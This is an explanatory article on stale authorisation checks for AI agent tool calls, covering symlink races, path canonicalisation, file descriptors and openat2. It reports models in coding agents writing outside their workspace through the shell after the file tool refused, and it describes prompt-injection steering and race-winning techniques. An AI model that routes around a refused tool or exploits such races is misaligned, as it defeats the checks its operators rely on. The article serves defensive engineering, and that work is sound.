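# Authorising AI agent tool calls when the target can change between check and use

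## How a tool call is authorised and how the check goes stale

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as editing files, running programs, fetching web pages and sending messages. The model itself produces only text, so it acts by writing a structured request, called a *tool call*, which a separate program, the *agent runtime*, carries out. The runtime normally checks each call against some rules before running it, because a model can misunderstand its task and because strangers can plant instructions in the files and pages it reads, a technique called prompt injection.

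The check inspects a description of the target, such as a file path or web address, but the tool acts on whatever that description refers to when the tool runs. If that differs from the target the check approved, the runtime performs an action it did not authorise. This flaw is much older than language models, and its best-known form is called TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use".

### One call, from the model to the disk

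Suppose a user asks a coding agent to write up some test results. The runtime has given the model a list of tools and their parameters. The model answers with a tool name, say `write_file`, and two arguments: the path `reports/summary.txt` and the text to store there. The runtime parses this answer and hands it to a policy. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a proposal for rule-based checks on agents, writes the policy step as a function:

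authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

Here T is the tool call (its name, parameters and context), P is a record of the agent's identity and limits, and Π is the set of rules. The function returns a signed log entry L and a decision D to allow, deny or escalate. If the decision is to escalate, a person reads the path on a screen and answers. The runtime starts the tool only after this. The tool asks the operating system to open the path, and the operating system looks up which file the path leads to at that moment.

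The check comes early in the sequence, and the choice of file comes at the end. The check inspects a *name*, such as a path string, URL, command line or record identifier. The action affects an *object*, such as the file or network endpoint behind the name. *Resolution* is the step that turns the name into the object. The kernel (the core of the operating system) resolves the name of a local file, while the remote service that stores a record resolves its identifier. The notation r(n, t) denotes the object to which name n resolves at time t.

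Policies use names because, as Commey (2026) observes in *Names Are Not Objects*, names are what the model emits and what a human can read. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the runtime holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be distinct. When they are, the runtime may be unable to examine the object.

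The timeline below follows the write to `reports/summary.txt` when something goes wrong.

| Time | Event | Where `reports/summary.txt` leads |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | The runtime checks the path and allows the write | A file inside the project |
| t2 | Another process replaces the directory `reports` with a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another path | A file outside the project |
| t3 | The tool opens the path and writes the text | The same outside file, which now holds the text |

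The *check-use gap* is the interval from t1 to t3. The path string stays the same throughout, the log records an approved write to `reports/summary.txt`, and the tool returns a success code. *Before the Tool Call* requires a deterministic policy, which always gives the same decision for the same inputs. Such a policy can't detect the change at t2 unless the context in T records where `reports` leads. Without that record, the inputs before and after t2 are identical, and the function correctly returns "allow" for both.

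### Why the operating system lets the write through

The kernel makes its own permission check at t3, and the write passes because the tool runs under the user's account, which may also write to the outside directory. The kernel checks against everything the user may do, although the policy had allowed only one file in one project. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Its example is the Unix call `open()`, where the caller presents no credential with the request, which either succeeds or fails.

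A *confused deputy* is a privileged program that someone leads into using its own authority on the wrong target. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing data because it had permission to write there. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one the operating system should apply to each file.

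Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a single reference that both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. The user would have had to hand over such a reference for the billing file, and a user with no right to write there would not have had one. (The word has nothing to do here with what a model is able to do.)

The target in Hardy's story, the billing file, never changes. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996), the classic account of the gap between check and use, traces the flaw to two security projects of the 1970s. Its standard example is a Unix program that runs with administrator rights and saves data to a file for an ordinary user. The program first calls `access` to check whether that user could write to the path, then calls `open` on the same path. If the path changes to point to a different file between the two calls, the program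 opens a file whose permissions it never checked.

Bishop and Dilger hold that a flaw is exploitable only if a later operation relies on the result of an earlier one and someone untrusted can invalidate that result in the interval between them. They attribute the flaw to the kind of reference the program holds. The kernel looks up a path again each time a program uses it. A *descriptor*, the handle that the operating system returns for an opened file, binds directly to the object, and a second process cannot redirect it. Miller and colleagues consider Unix descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. The difference is that an ordinary access-control list governs the channel processes use to pass descriptors to each other.

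### Three failures that need different remedies

An approved action can hit the wrong target, or hit the right one without permission, in at least three ways. People tend to call all of these a stale check, but fixing one can leave the others open.

The first is a misread alias. An *alias* is a second name for an object, and a check whose rules cover only one name can give the wrong result for the other. Suppose `reports` was already a link to the outside directory before t1. Then r(n, t1) and r(n, t3) are the same object, and nothing has gone stale. The check was wrong from the start because it tested the spelling of the path instead of the file it leads to. Removing the gap between check and use would not help, nor would repeating the check. The runtime has to resolve the name first and apply its rules to the result.

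In the timeline above, the object changes, so r(n, t1) differs from r(n, t3). Resolving the path first does not prevent this, because a fully resolved path is still a name. Commey notes that anything that can modify the directory tree can swap a directory for a link after the runtime has resolved the path. The runtime must either carry the object itself from check to use, for instance as a descriptor, or compare the object's identity at use with its identity at check and refuse the call if they differ. Bishop and Dilger point out that a change can affect either which object a name refers to or the object itself. If someone edits an approved script in place, a descriptor still refers to that script, with its new contents. Detecting the edit requires comparing contents or version numbers.

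Programmers confuse these two failures in practice. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026) describes both in runc, a widely used program for starting containers. In CVE-2021-30465, an attacker could replace a directory with a link after runc checked the path but before it mounted a file system there. The fix introduced a new flaw, CVE-2023-27561. To confirm that `/proc` was an ordinary directory, runc followed any links and then checked the result, so a link placed there in advance could pass. Resolving the path before checking it was correct, but runc checked only that the destination was a directory, not that it was the right one.

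The remaining failure is a stale permission, where the object is the same and unmodified but the grounds for the permission no longer hold. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software deployment, after which the owner revokes the only approval for it. Because the artifact, target and specification have not changed, a check on the resource's version passes and the service deploys the software against the owner's wishes. Resolving names more carefully or using a descriptor would not help, because both would still lead to the right file. The service has to check whether the permission is still valid, in the same step that makes the effect permanent.

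Santos-Grueiro tested this with three models working as coding agents in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework. A publication service that checked only the resource applied all twelve production writes whose approval had been revoked, while one that also checked current authority applied none. Twelve is a small sample, but the result follows almost directly from what each service checks. Permissions can also outlive their purpose when nobody revokes them. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) reports that the agent Goose keeps approvals in a file and matches later calls against them by tool identity.

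### Who can change the target

An attacker who poisons a repository acts before the session begins. In Commey's threat model, the attacker can plant symbolic links, hard links (additional directory entries for the same file) and configuration for the version-control program git. Planted files don't change by themselves, so on their own they mostly lead to misread aliases. To change an object between check and use, the attacker also needs code to run, such as a build script or a test.

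A process that the agent started earlier can change the target after the check. For example, a script can leave behind a background process that waits for the next check and then swaps a directory. Commey found this flaw in an early version of the confinement system that *Names Are Not Objects* presents. With both defences against it removed, the swap succeeded in all ten trials.

Other agents and users may share the workspace, or own the record or approval that a call depends on. A remote server can change what it returns each time a tool contacts it, without any access to the user's machine. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

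Prompt injection makes the attacker's job easier than it was in 1996, when the attacker typically needed an account on the machine and write access to a directory that the privileged program used. A coding agent already has write access to its workspace, and text in an issue or a web page may be enough to steer it. The agent can run a script that creates the link in one tool call and request a write through it in a later one. Each call looks ordinary when the runtime checks it alone. Because the steered agent chooses the order of its own calls, the attacker doesn't need to win a race if the link is in place before the second check. An attacker who does have to act between two calls has time to do so. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.7 seconds between dependent calls in a simulated Slack workspace, most of which the model spent interpreting the first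 result. A call that waits for a person to approve it can stay open for far longer.

This can also happen without an attacker. A developer who moves `reports` to a bigger disk and leaves a link behind so that old paths keep working has performed step t2. Lilienthal and Hong's definition accordingly includes changes by any external process. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a budget example. A team has spent nine credits and has room for one more. Two operations check the budget at about the same time, both correctly find nine credits spent, both proceed, and the total reaches eleven. A defence has to compare the state at the check with the state at the use, whoever changed it, because neither case involves malicious intent that it could detect.

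### How much research addresses the problem

Little research directly addresses tool calls whose target changes between check and use. Rashidi's July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorts 39 papers published since 2023 into 17 categories and places only two, *Mind the Gap* and *Atomicity for Agents*, in the category for check-use races.

That count probably makes the neglect look worse than it is. Rashidi searched by following citations, did not claim to be exhaustive, and put each paper in only one category. The survey also names four root causes that cut across the categories, including authorisation that is "checked once and trusted forever". Rashidi links this cause to five categories containing 14 papers, although the link is secondary for two of those categories, which contain five of the papers. Newer work also addresses this cause.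 *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) issues a single-use permit and validates it at the moment of the effect, so a policy change in between voids the earlier decision. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) tests just before the effect whether the authority and the policy behind a call still hold.

Rashidi's phrase describes changed objects and stale permissions well, but not misread aliases, where the first check was already wrong. The distinction affects where developers should put their effort. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 fixed security advisories from three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, for example because a script was rewritten or a policy tightened. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent executed, and nothing had changed between approval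 and execution. Those twelve are a broader group than file aliases, and advisories from three products are not a random sample, but repeating the same check would not have caught any of the twelve.

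## Checking file paths

File tools usually keep an agent inside its project by testing the path before they open the file. The tests range from comparing strings to following every symbolic link, and each catches unsafe paths that the simpler ones miss. With any of them, the tool can still open a different file from the one it checked, because the operating system looks up the path again when the tool opens the file.

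### How the kernel looks up a path

A Unix-like file system keeps the details of each file and directory in a record called an *inode*. The inode's number and the number of the device it is on together identify the file, whatever its path. File names are stored in directories rather than in inodes. Each directory is a list that pairs names with inode numbers.

To open `/home/ana/project/reports/summary.txt`, the kernel starts at the root directory and finds the entry `home`, which leads to the inode of the next directory. It checks that the program may search that directory, looks for `ana` in it, and repeats this until it reaches the last component. If a component is a symbolic link, the kernel follows the path stored in the link before continuing with the rest of the original path. If a component is `..`, the kernel moves to the parent of the directory it has reached.

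The result of a path check holds only for the lookup that produced it. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues point out in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* that the mapping from names to inodes is mutable by design. People rely on this whenever they rename a folder or replace a file, but it also means that two lookups of the same path, a few microseconds apart, can lead to different files.

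### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

Suppose the agent may only access files in `/home/ana/project`. The simplest check tests whether the path begins with that string. It rejects `/etc/passwd`, but it accepts `/home/ana/project-old/keys.txt`, which is in a different directory whose name starts the same way. Adding a slash to the end of the prefix fixes this, but the check still accepts `/home/ana/project/../notes.txt`, which starts with the prefix but points to a file outside the project.

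A better check first simplifies the string by deleting each `..` along with the component before it. The last example becomes `/home/ana/notes.txt`, and the prefix test rejects it. But this only edits the text and doesn't account for links. If `reports` is a link to `/srv/shared`, the path `reports/summary.txt` appears to stay in the project but leads to `/srv/shared/summary.txt`. When a path contains links, deleting `..` can also change which file it refers to. The kernel resolves `reports/../summary.txt` to `/srv/summary.txt`, because `/srv` is the parent of the linked directory, while the simplified string points to a file in the project.

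*Canonicalisation* finds where a path leads. A function such as `realpath` follows every link in the path and returns an absolute path that contained no links and no `..` at the time of the lookup. `O_NOFOLLOW`, an option that makes an open fail if the path is a symbolic link, is more limited. Tsafrir and colleagues note that it applies only to the last component, so the kernel still follows a link such as `reports` in the middle of a path.

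Canonicalisation works well against a bad path that doesn't change between check and use. Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, built agents with LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. They gave each agent a list of files to retrieve, with two legitimate attachments and one path that used `..` to reach customer credentials. All four setups retrieved the attachments and blocked access to the credentials. The first three used canonical path checks, and OpenClaw relied on a sandbox.

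If a tool checks the canonical path but then opens the path the model originally supplied, anyone who can change where a link in the original path points can redirect the open. In the strongest of the usual checks, the tool opens the canonical path itself, which does not pass through that link. To redirect the open, an attacker then has to replace the file or one of the real directories on the path with a link.

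The table shows which problems each check stops.

| Check | `..` in the path | Link already in place | Link re-pointed after the check | Real directory swapped for a link after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String prefix | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Prefix after removing `..` | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Canonicalise, then open the original path | Stopped | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
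| Canonicalise, then open the canonical path | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |

### Hard links, letter case and missing files

Canonicalisation does not resolve some aliases, even when nothing changes between check and use. Hard links are equivalent names for the same file, so `realpath` has no link to follow and returns whichever name it was given. In Commey's example, a rule protects `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, but does not apply to a request for `CHANGELOG.txt`, which is a hard link to it. A hard link inside the project can also refer to a file that has another name outside it, and the canonical path will still be inside the project.

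The inode records how many names a file has, but not what they are. Commey's system therefore requires a person's approval before it reads any regular file with more than one name. This rule also applies to files that someone linked for harmless reasons, because a check based on names cannot distinguish harmless links from harmful ones.

Letter case causes a similar problem. By default, macOS treats `.ENV` and `.env` as the same file, so a rule that compares exact strings protects only one spelling. Canonicalising helps if the file exists, because `realpath` on macOS returns the spelling stored on disk. A file that does not exist yet has no stored spelling, so an agent could create `.VSCODE/tasks.json`, and the editor would later load it as its own `.vscode/tasks.json`, which can define commands to run. Commey's rules ignore case for this reason.

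Write tools often have to create a file, and sometimes the directories above it, so there is no complete path to resolve. The resolver that Commey describes follows links in the part of the path that exists, adds the remaining components as written, and refuses any `..` among them. The result can become wrong if another process creates a link at one of the missing components before the write, because an ordinary open will follow it.

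Programs that create temporary files have long had this flaw. Tsafrir and colleagues describe RaceGuard, a 2001 system that dealt with it by changing the kernel. The kernel recorded which names a program had looked for and not found, and if a file had since appeared under one of those names, the program's attempt to open it failed. This works for only one pattern of calls and requires a modified kernel, which a developer shipping a file tool can't count on users having.

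### The second lookup

A canonical path is still only a name, so when the tool passes it to `open`, the kernel resolves it again from the root and follows any symbolic link that has appeared since `realpath` ran.

Tsafrir and colleagues describe a clean-up script that runs with administrator rights and deletes old files from a shared temporary directory. The script checks that a subdirectory is a real directory and not a link, then deletes a file inside it by path. If someone replaces the subdirectory with a link after the check, the script deletes a file of the same name elsewhere on the system, even though the check was correct when it ran.

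Moving the check into a library does not help if the library returns the path as a string. In the runc race condition CVE-2021-30465, runc resolved the path with a function called SecureJoin but then passed the result to the mount call as a string. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* notes that such a function cannot stop an attacker from changing the path's components before the caller uses them.

Lazer and colleagues tested for this gap in the same four frameworks. They asked an agent to read a report through a symbolic link to a harmless file in the permitted directory. The link changed to point to a private file outside that directory after the path was validated but before the file was read. All four setups read the private file, though they kept the approval in different places. LangChain kept it in the tool's own state, and LangGraph kept it in the state shared between workflow steps. In AutoGen,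 one agent validated the path and passed a record to another agent, which read the file. OpenClaw used its runtime's file interface.

These results are better evidence about a coding pattern than about the frameworks. Lazer and colleagues caution that their outcomes describe the configurations they built, not guarantees that a framework does or doesn't provide. They report one verdict per framework without giving the number of trials. They also placed the change between the check and the use themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often a real attacker would manage it. Their use of an older model, gpt-4o-mini, matters little because the failure happens in the file tool after the model has made its request.

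Since the read followed the re-pointed link, the tools must have opened the original path instead of a stored canonical one. Opening the canonical path would have protected against this change, but not against the replacement of a real directory, which the experiment did not include.

### What deployed coding agents check

Widely used coding agents differ in where they enforce the limits of a project. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) compared Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI by running each in a fresh container and trying to write a marker file outside the workspace in four ways: directly through the file tool, through a symbolic link, through a path with `..`, and with a shell command. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, to test whether the runtime would block a write regardless of what a model decided. In others, a real model chose what to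 do.

Each agent has a bypass mode that switches off most permission checks. Gemini CLI's file tool checks the path in its own code and blocked the outside write even in this mode, including attempts through `..` and a link. The file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI allowed the write in bypass mode. In their default modes and those that allow edits, Codex CLI relies on a kernel sandbox and Claude Code asks the user for approval.

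A shell command got past all three agents in bypass mode, so the refusal by Gemini CLI's file tool gave little protection in practice. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Li and colleagues point out that five out of five is weak evidence for a rate, since the true rate could be as low as 57%. But one success is enough to show that a model can bypass the file tool this way without anyone trying to trick it.

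These results concern aliases and missing checks. None of the four routes involves a change between the check and the write, so Gemini CLI's refusal of an existing link does not show that it would block a write if the target were swapped after the check. A file tool that checks paths is vulnerable to such a swap unless it also controls how it opens the file. A kernel sandbox is better protected because the kernel applies the rule as part of the access and doesn't rely on an earlier check.

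Developers can also add path checks as *hooks*, code that the runtime executes before each tool call. A hook runs outside the model, so injected text can't override its rule. But it is also separate from the operation that opens the file, so the target can change between the two. Li and colleagues compare hooks to the system-call wrappers of earlier security products, which intercepted a program's requests in the same way and failed because of concurrent changes.

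If a file's contents changed after the agent read it, Claude Code's write tool rejected an edit based on the old version, while the write tools in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the newer text. Claude Code's check protects a colleague's work from an outdated edit, but it is separate from checking whether the path still leads to the approved place. None of the three agents checked for changed contents when writing through the shell.

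### Races and aliases in disclosed flaws

Disclosed flaws include both kinds of failure, and each kind needs a different fix. Commey reports an alias failure in six coding assistants, which could be made to write to a file through a planted link. The approval prompt showed the link's name instead of the file it pointed to. The link existed before the check, so resolving it first would have revealed the problem.

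CVE-2025-23359 is a race condition in NVIDIA's software for giving containers access to graphics cards. According to *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, the software validated a library file and then mounted it by path, so an attacker could swap the file between the two steps and expose files from the host machine inside the container. Resolving the path more thoroughly at the start would not have fixed this, because the initial check was accurate. The fixed version finishes without making that mount.

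CVE-2025-31133 is a vulnerability in how runc hides sensitive system files from a container, which it does by mounting the empty device `/dev/null` over them. If an attacker hid `/dev/null` just before one of these mounts, runc left the sensitive file exposed and reported nothing. The timing matters, as in any race, but *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* notes that there was no earlier check to go out of date. Instead, runc failed to check that the protection had taken effect.

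Fixes for races are often incomplete because part of the program still looks up a file by name. The same researchers reran attacks against repaired versions of several programs. In the time-keeping program chrony and the package manager rpm, they found that the repaired code still looked up some paths by name, and a variant of the original attack worked on those paths. The Debian 12 Linux distribution listed its rpm package as fixed even though it contained the incomplete repair.

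Careful programmers make these mistakes too. Tsafrir and colleagues counted 450 vulnerabilities described as "symlink attacks" in the US National Vulnerability Database by September 2007, in software that included Firefox, OpenSSL and Samba. They argue that such races are harder to fix than many other bugs because the programmer has to make two operations act as one, using system calls not designed for this.

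### Why a faster check doesn't close the gap

A developer might accept that a race exists and try to make it too short to exploit. The trouble is that an attacker can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, an attacker who makes n = 300 tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer halves p to 0.005 by making the check faster, the attacker needs 600 tries for the same chance. For small p, reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p tries, so shortening the gap between check and use forces the attacker to make proportionally more tries but never brings the chance of success to zero.

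An ordinary agent session can give an attacker many tries. Lilienthal and Hong measured an average gap of 1.7 seconds between dependent tool calls, and at that rate 300 calls take less than nine minutes. Many of the failures would not look suspicious, because when the swap comes too late, the log shows a normal read of a permitted file. A swap that comes too early produces a refusal. A runtime could limit n by stopping the agent after several refusals, but late swaps would not count towards that limit.

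Even a very short gap between check and use can be easy to exploit. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* measured a median gap of at most 28 microseconds for the runc flaw CVE-2021-30465, yet the attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 unassisted runs. At that rate, nine runs give a better than 95% chance of at least one success. When the researchers paused runc just before it used the path and resumed it only after the swap was complete, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs.

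The formula also shows why a failed attack is poor evidence that a fix works. If p is 0.01, 100 attacks on a program that is still vulnerable will all fail about 37% of the time. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* found that test programs that checked only the outcome wrongly labelled software known to be vulnerable as fixed more than 800 times, in trials where the swap didn't happen at the right moment. Developers testing a file tool should pause it between check and use and make the swap during the pause.

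### Repeating the check

Checking several times looks more promising, because the attacker then has to win several races in a row. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) develops this approach for the race between `access` and `open` that Bishop and Dilger describe.

Dean and Hu began by proving that rechecking can't give certainty. The proof assumes that the program can judge permission only by path, that no check also returns a fixed reference to the file, and that the attacker can win every race. The attacker puts the permitted file in place just before each check and the forbidden file just after it, so every check passes. All calls other than the checks reach the same forbidden file, so comparing their results doesn't reveal the swap. They note that the argument also applies to any check and use that a program can't combine into one step, such as canonicalising a path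 and then opening it.

Their defence assumes that the attacker doesn't always win. After the usual `access` and `open`, the program repeats the pair k more times, each time confirming that it has opened the same file as before. With k = 1, the path must lead to a permitted file at each `access` and to the same forbidden file at each `open`, so the attacker needs three well-timed swaps. In general, the attacker needs 2k + 1 swaps, and if each succeeds independently with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability of about p^(2k+1). The program's work grows linearly with k, while the attacker's chance of success shrinks exponentially.

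Dean and Hu's measurements seemed to support this. Their attack on the unprotected pair of calls succeeded 14 times in a million tries on a single-processor FreeBSD machine and 117,573 times in a million on a machine with two processors. Even at the lower rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in about 214,000 tries, which would have taken under three hours at the speed of their test. With one extra round, they saw no successes. They recommended k = 7, which gives an attack a 10^−15 chance of success if p is 0.1.

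The researchers had to add short pauses of random length to the program under attack, making the races easier to win, in order to see the effect of each round. These are the results on Linux.

| Extra rounds (k) | Swaps needed | Successes in 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99,992 |
| 1 | 3 | 43,479 |
| 2 | 5 | 16,479 |
| 3 | 7 | 5,931 |
| 4 | 9 | 1,773 |
| 5 | 11 | 550 |

A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) attacked the defence at its recommended setting of k = 7, in a paper with the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. They succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. If the 15 races in each trial were equally hard and independent, the attacker must have won each one more than 99% of the time.

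The attack made p close to 1, so raising it to the fifteenth power made little difference. Borisov and colleagues exploited the way the kernel looks up a path one component at a time. They supplied a path through so many directories that the kernel had to stop and wait for the disk, and they found a way to detect when each lookup had begun. Changing a part of the path that the kernel had already passed did not affect the current lookup but redirected the next one, so the attacker could prepare each swap while the program was waiting. Random delays between the calls gave no protection, because the attacker no longer had to guess the timing.

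The attack still worked with more than 100 extra rounds, and against a version that made its calls in a random order. Dean and Hu had reasoned that a faster processor would usually get through both calls before another program had a turn. Borisov and colleagues replied that the attacker benefits from the gap between processor and disk speeds, which was growing. Storage has changed a great deal since 2005, so their success rates may not apply to a modern laptop. Their reasoning still applies, because the defence works only if the attacker loses some races, and the attacker controlled the path that determined how long each race lasted. An agent that follows injected instructions has similar control, since it can create directories in its workspace and choose the path it sends to the file tool.

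Tsafrir and colleagues quote Hu as writing that the scheme had been "beautifully and thoroughly demolished". They proposed another probabilistic defence and tested it against a hypothetical attacker with perfect knowledge of the program's progress. Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) broke that defence and a kernel-based system for detecting races, and concluded that programmers should use methods that have been proved secure.

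Repeated checking would suit agents badly even if it were secure, because it requires that a program can repeat both the check and the use without side effects. Opening a file to read it usually meets this condition, but deleting or renaming a file doesn't, and neither does creating one only if it doesn't already exist. A check after one of these actions is too late to prevent it. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* therefore counts a program as vulnerable if it acts on the swapped object and only then detects the swap and stops.

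Dean and Hu's proof assumes that the program has to check a file by its path. It doesn't apply if the program can open the file first, keep its descriptor, and run the check on the open file.

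## Opening files through descriptors

A file tool can avoid the second lookup by opening the file first, asking the operating system which file it opened, and then reading or writing through the same descriptor.

The two orders look like this for the write to `reports/summary.txt`:

```
# Two lookups
if allowed("reports/summary.txt"):
    write("reports/summary.txt", text)

# One lookup
file = open("reports/summary.txt")    # without emptying it
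if allowed(file):
    write(file, text)
```

Suppose that, in the second version, another process replaces `reports` with a link to an outside directory. If this happens after the open, the descriptor still refers to the file in the project, and the tool writes the text there. If it happens before the open, the tool opens the outside file, but the check then examines that file and rejects it.

Opening a file can have effects that a later check cannot undo. Depending on its options, an open can create a missing file or empty an existing one, so the tool has to leave those options off until the check has passed. The Linux manual page *openat2(2)* gives a less obvious example, in which a program acquires a controlling terminal by opening a special link under `/proc`. Preventing the lookup from leaving the workspace is therefore safer than opening whatever the path leads to and inspecting it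 afterwards.

The system call `fstat` reports an open file's type, device, inode number and number of hard links, but it doesn't return a path, and people write rules about paths. A tool that applies such rules needs to connect the path it checked to the file it opened.

### Walking the path one component at a time

The broker in Commey's system, a trusted process that handles files on the agent's behalf, makes this connection in two stages. It first resolves the requested path, applies the rules to the result, and records the device and inode number of the file. It then opens the resolved path as follows:

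```
expected = device and inode recorded at the check

root = descriptor for the workspace directory
dir  = openat(root, "reports", O_RDONLY | O_NOFOLLOW)
file = openat(dir, "summary.txt", O_RDONLY | O_NOFOLLOW)

if device and inode of file differ from expected:
    refuse
return contents read from file
```

`openat` looks up a name in a directory the program already has open, instead of starting from the root of the file system. Because each call receives a single component, `O_NOFOLLOW` now covers the whole path. If `reports` has become a link, the first `openat` fails. If someone replaces `reports` after that call, `dir` still refers to the original directory, and the kernel looks for `summary.txt` there.

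The final inode comparison catches changes that involve no link. After the rules had allowed a request for `reports/summary.txt`, another process could rename the protected file `.env` to that path. Every step of the walk would succeed, but the inode number would differ and the broker would refuse the read. The broker would also refuse the read after a harmless change, since many editors save a document by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. In that case the tool can resolve the path again and apply the rules to the new file.

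A recorded inode number is weaker evidence of a file's identity than an open descriptor. After someone deletes a file, the file system may give its inode number to a new one, so the two numbers could match even though the files differ. This can't happen while a program has the original file open, because the kernel keeps the inode in use. A runtime can therefore hold the descriptor from check to use, but it must keep the file open for as long as the decision takes.

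Paths containing `..` need separate treatment because moving a directory gives it a different parent. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) describes a race in which an attacker moves a directory closer to the root of the tree while the kernel is partway through such a path. The remaining `..` steps then climb higher than they should. Commey's broker avoids this because the resolved path contains no `..`.

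### The directory-swap trials

An early version of Commey's broker opened the canonical path as a string and used `O_NOFOLLOW` only on the last component, so it could still follow a link that had replaced a real directory earlier in the path. Commey added the component walk and, as an independent defence, stopped programs started by the broker from creating other processes. A script therefore cannot leave a background process behind to swap the directory later.

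The test of the two defences used a Python script that left a background process running. While the agent was reading a file through a workspace directory, that process replaced the directory with a link to the user's home directory. Each trial used a fresh workspace and a read window of 2.8 seconds.

| Configuration | Successful swaps in 10 trials |
|---|---|
| Direct tool access, no confinement | 10 |
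| Full system without the walk or the process ban | 10 |
| Full system without the walk | 0 |
| Full system without the process ban | 0 |
| Full system | 0 |

Ten trials alone would be weak evidence, since an attack that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten about one time in 20. But the swap worked every time without the defences, so poor timing is unlikely to explain the zeros. The way each defence works also explains its zero. The ban leaves no process to make the swap, and with the walk, the read either fails at the link or continues in the original directory.

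The trials covered only reads and only this kind of swap. They also don't show that a developer can drop either defence without losing protection. The process ban stops build tools that start child processes, so a deployment that needs those tools has to rely on the walk. The walk doesn't protect against a background process that edits the contents of the right file.

### Writing by replacement

A tool could write through the descriptor it has checked, which would change the file in place. If the tool crashed halfway, the file would hold a mixture of old and new text, and another program might read it in that state. If the file had a second name outside the project, the new text would appear there too.

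Commey's broker replaces the file instead. It walks to the `reports` directory, creates a temporary file there, writes the text to it, and renames it to `summary.txt` with `renameat`. The rename changes the directory entry in one step, so a program that opens `summary.txt` gets either the complete old file or the complete new one. If someone has put a symbolic link at that name, `renameat` replaces the link and leaves its target unchanged.

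The new file has its own inode, so any hard link to the old file keeps the old text. This protects an outside file from the change, but it also separates names that were meant to refer to the same file. The new file also lacks the old one's metadata unless the tool copies it. The replacement function in cap-std-ext, a Rust library, preserves access permissions but not extended attributes, the extra labels that some file systems store with a file.

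Before the rename, the broker calls `fstatat` to confirm that `summary.txt` is still the file it authorised. The check and the rename are separate system calls, so another process could put a different file at that name between them. `renameat` has no argument that makes the rename depend on the current file's inode number. The new text would still go to the approved name in the directory the broker had reached, but it would replace a file the broker had not checked, such as a colleague's newer version.

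This pair of calls is safe against the agent in Commey's design because the broker handles one request at a time and the process ban ensures that no program started for the agent is still running between requests. Nothing under the agent's control can therefore act between the comparison and the rename. Commey acknowledges that this argument doesn't cover a process outside the system, such as the developer's editor. The same two calls aren't guaranteed to be safe in a file tool that lacks either of these restrictions.

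Creating a new file is simpler, because a single call can both check and act. Calling `open` with `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL` creates the file only if nothing has that name yet, and otherwise fails. But other programs may see the new file before the tool has finished writing it.

A descriptor still refers to a directory after someone renames or moves it. If the developer moves `reports` out of the project while the broker holds it open, the broker will write the new summary there. An agent could exploit this only if it could already move directories out of its workspace.

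### Restricting the lookup in the kernel

Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, which can restrict the whole path lookup in one call. A program passes it a directory descriptor, a path and flags that govern how the kernel resolves every component of the path. With the flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the open fails if any step leaves the directory. The kernel allows links and `..` that stay inside the directory, but it rejects an absolute link even when its target is inside. If directories are moving during the lookup and the kernel can't verify that a `..` stayed inside, it returns an error and the program can try again.

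The companion flags change what the kernel accepts, and the stricter ones can make legitimate files unreachable.

| Flag | Effect on the lookup | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Fails if it leaves the directory | Absolute links, even to targets inside |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treats the directory as `/`, including for absolute links | Links meant to reach the real root |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Fails at any symbolic link | Projects and systems that use links for convenience |
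| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | Fails at special links, mostly under `/proc`, that lead straight to an object | Programs that reopen files through `/proc` |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Fails at any mount point | Workspaces that contain mounted directories |

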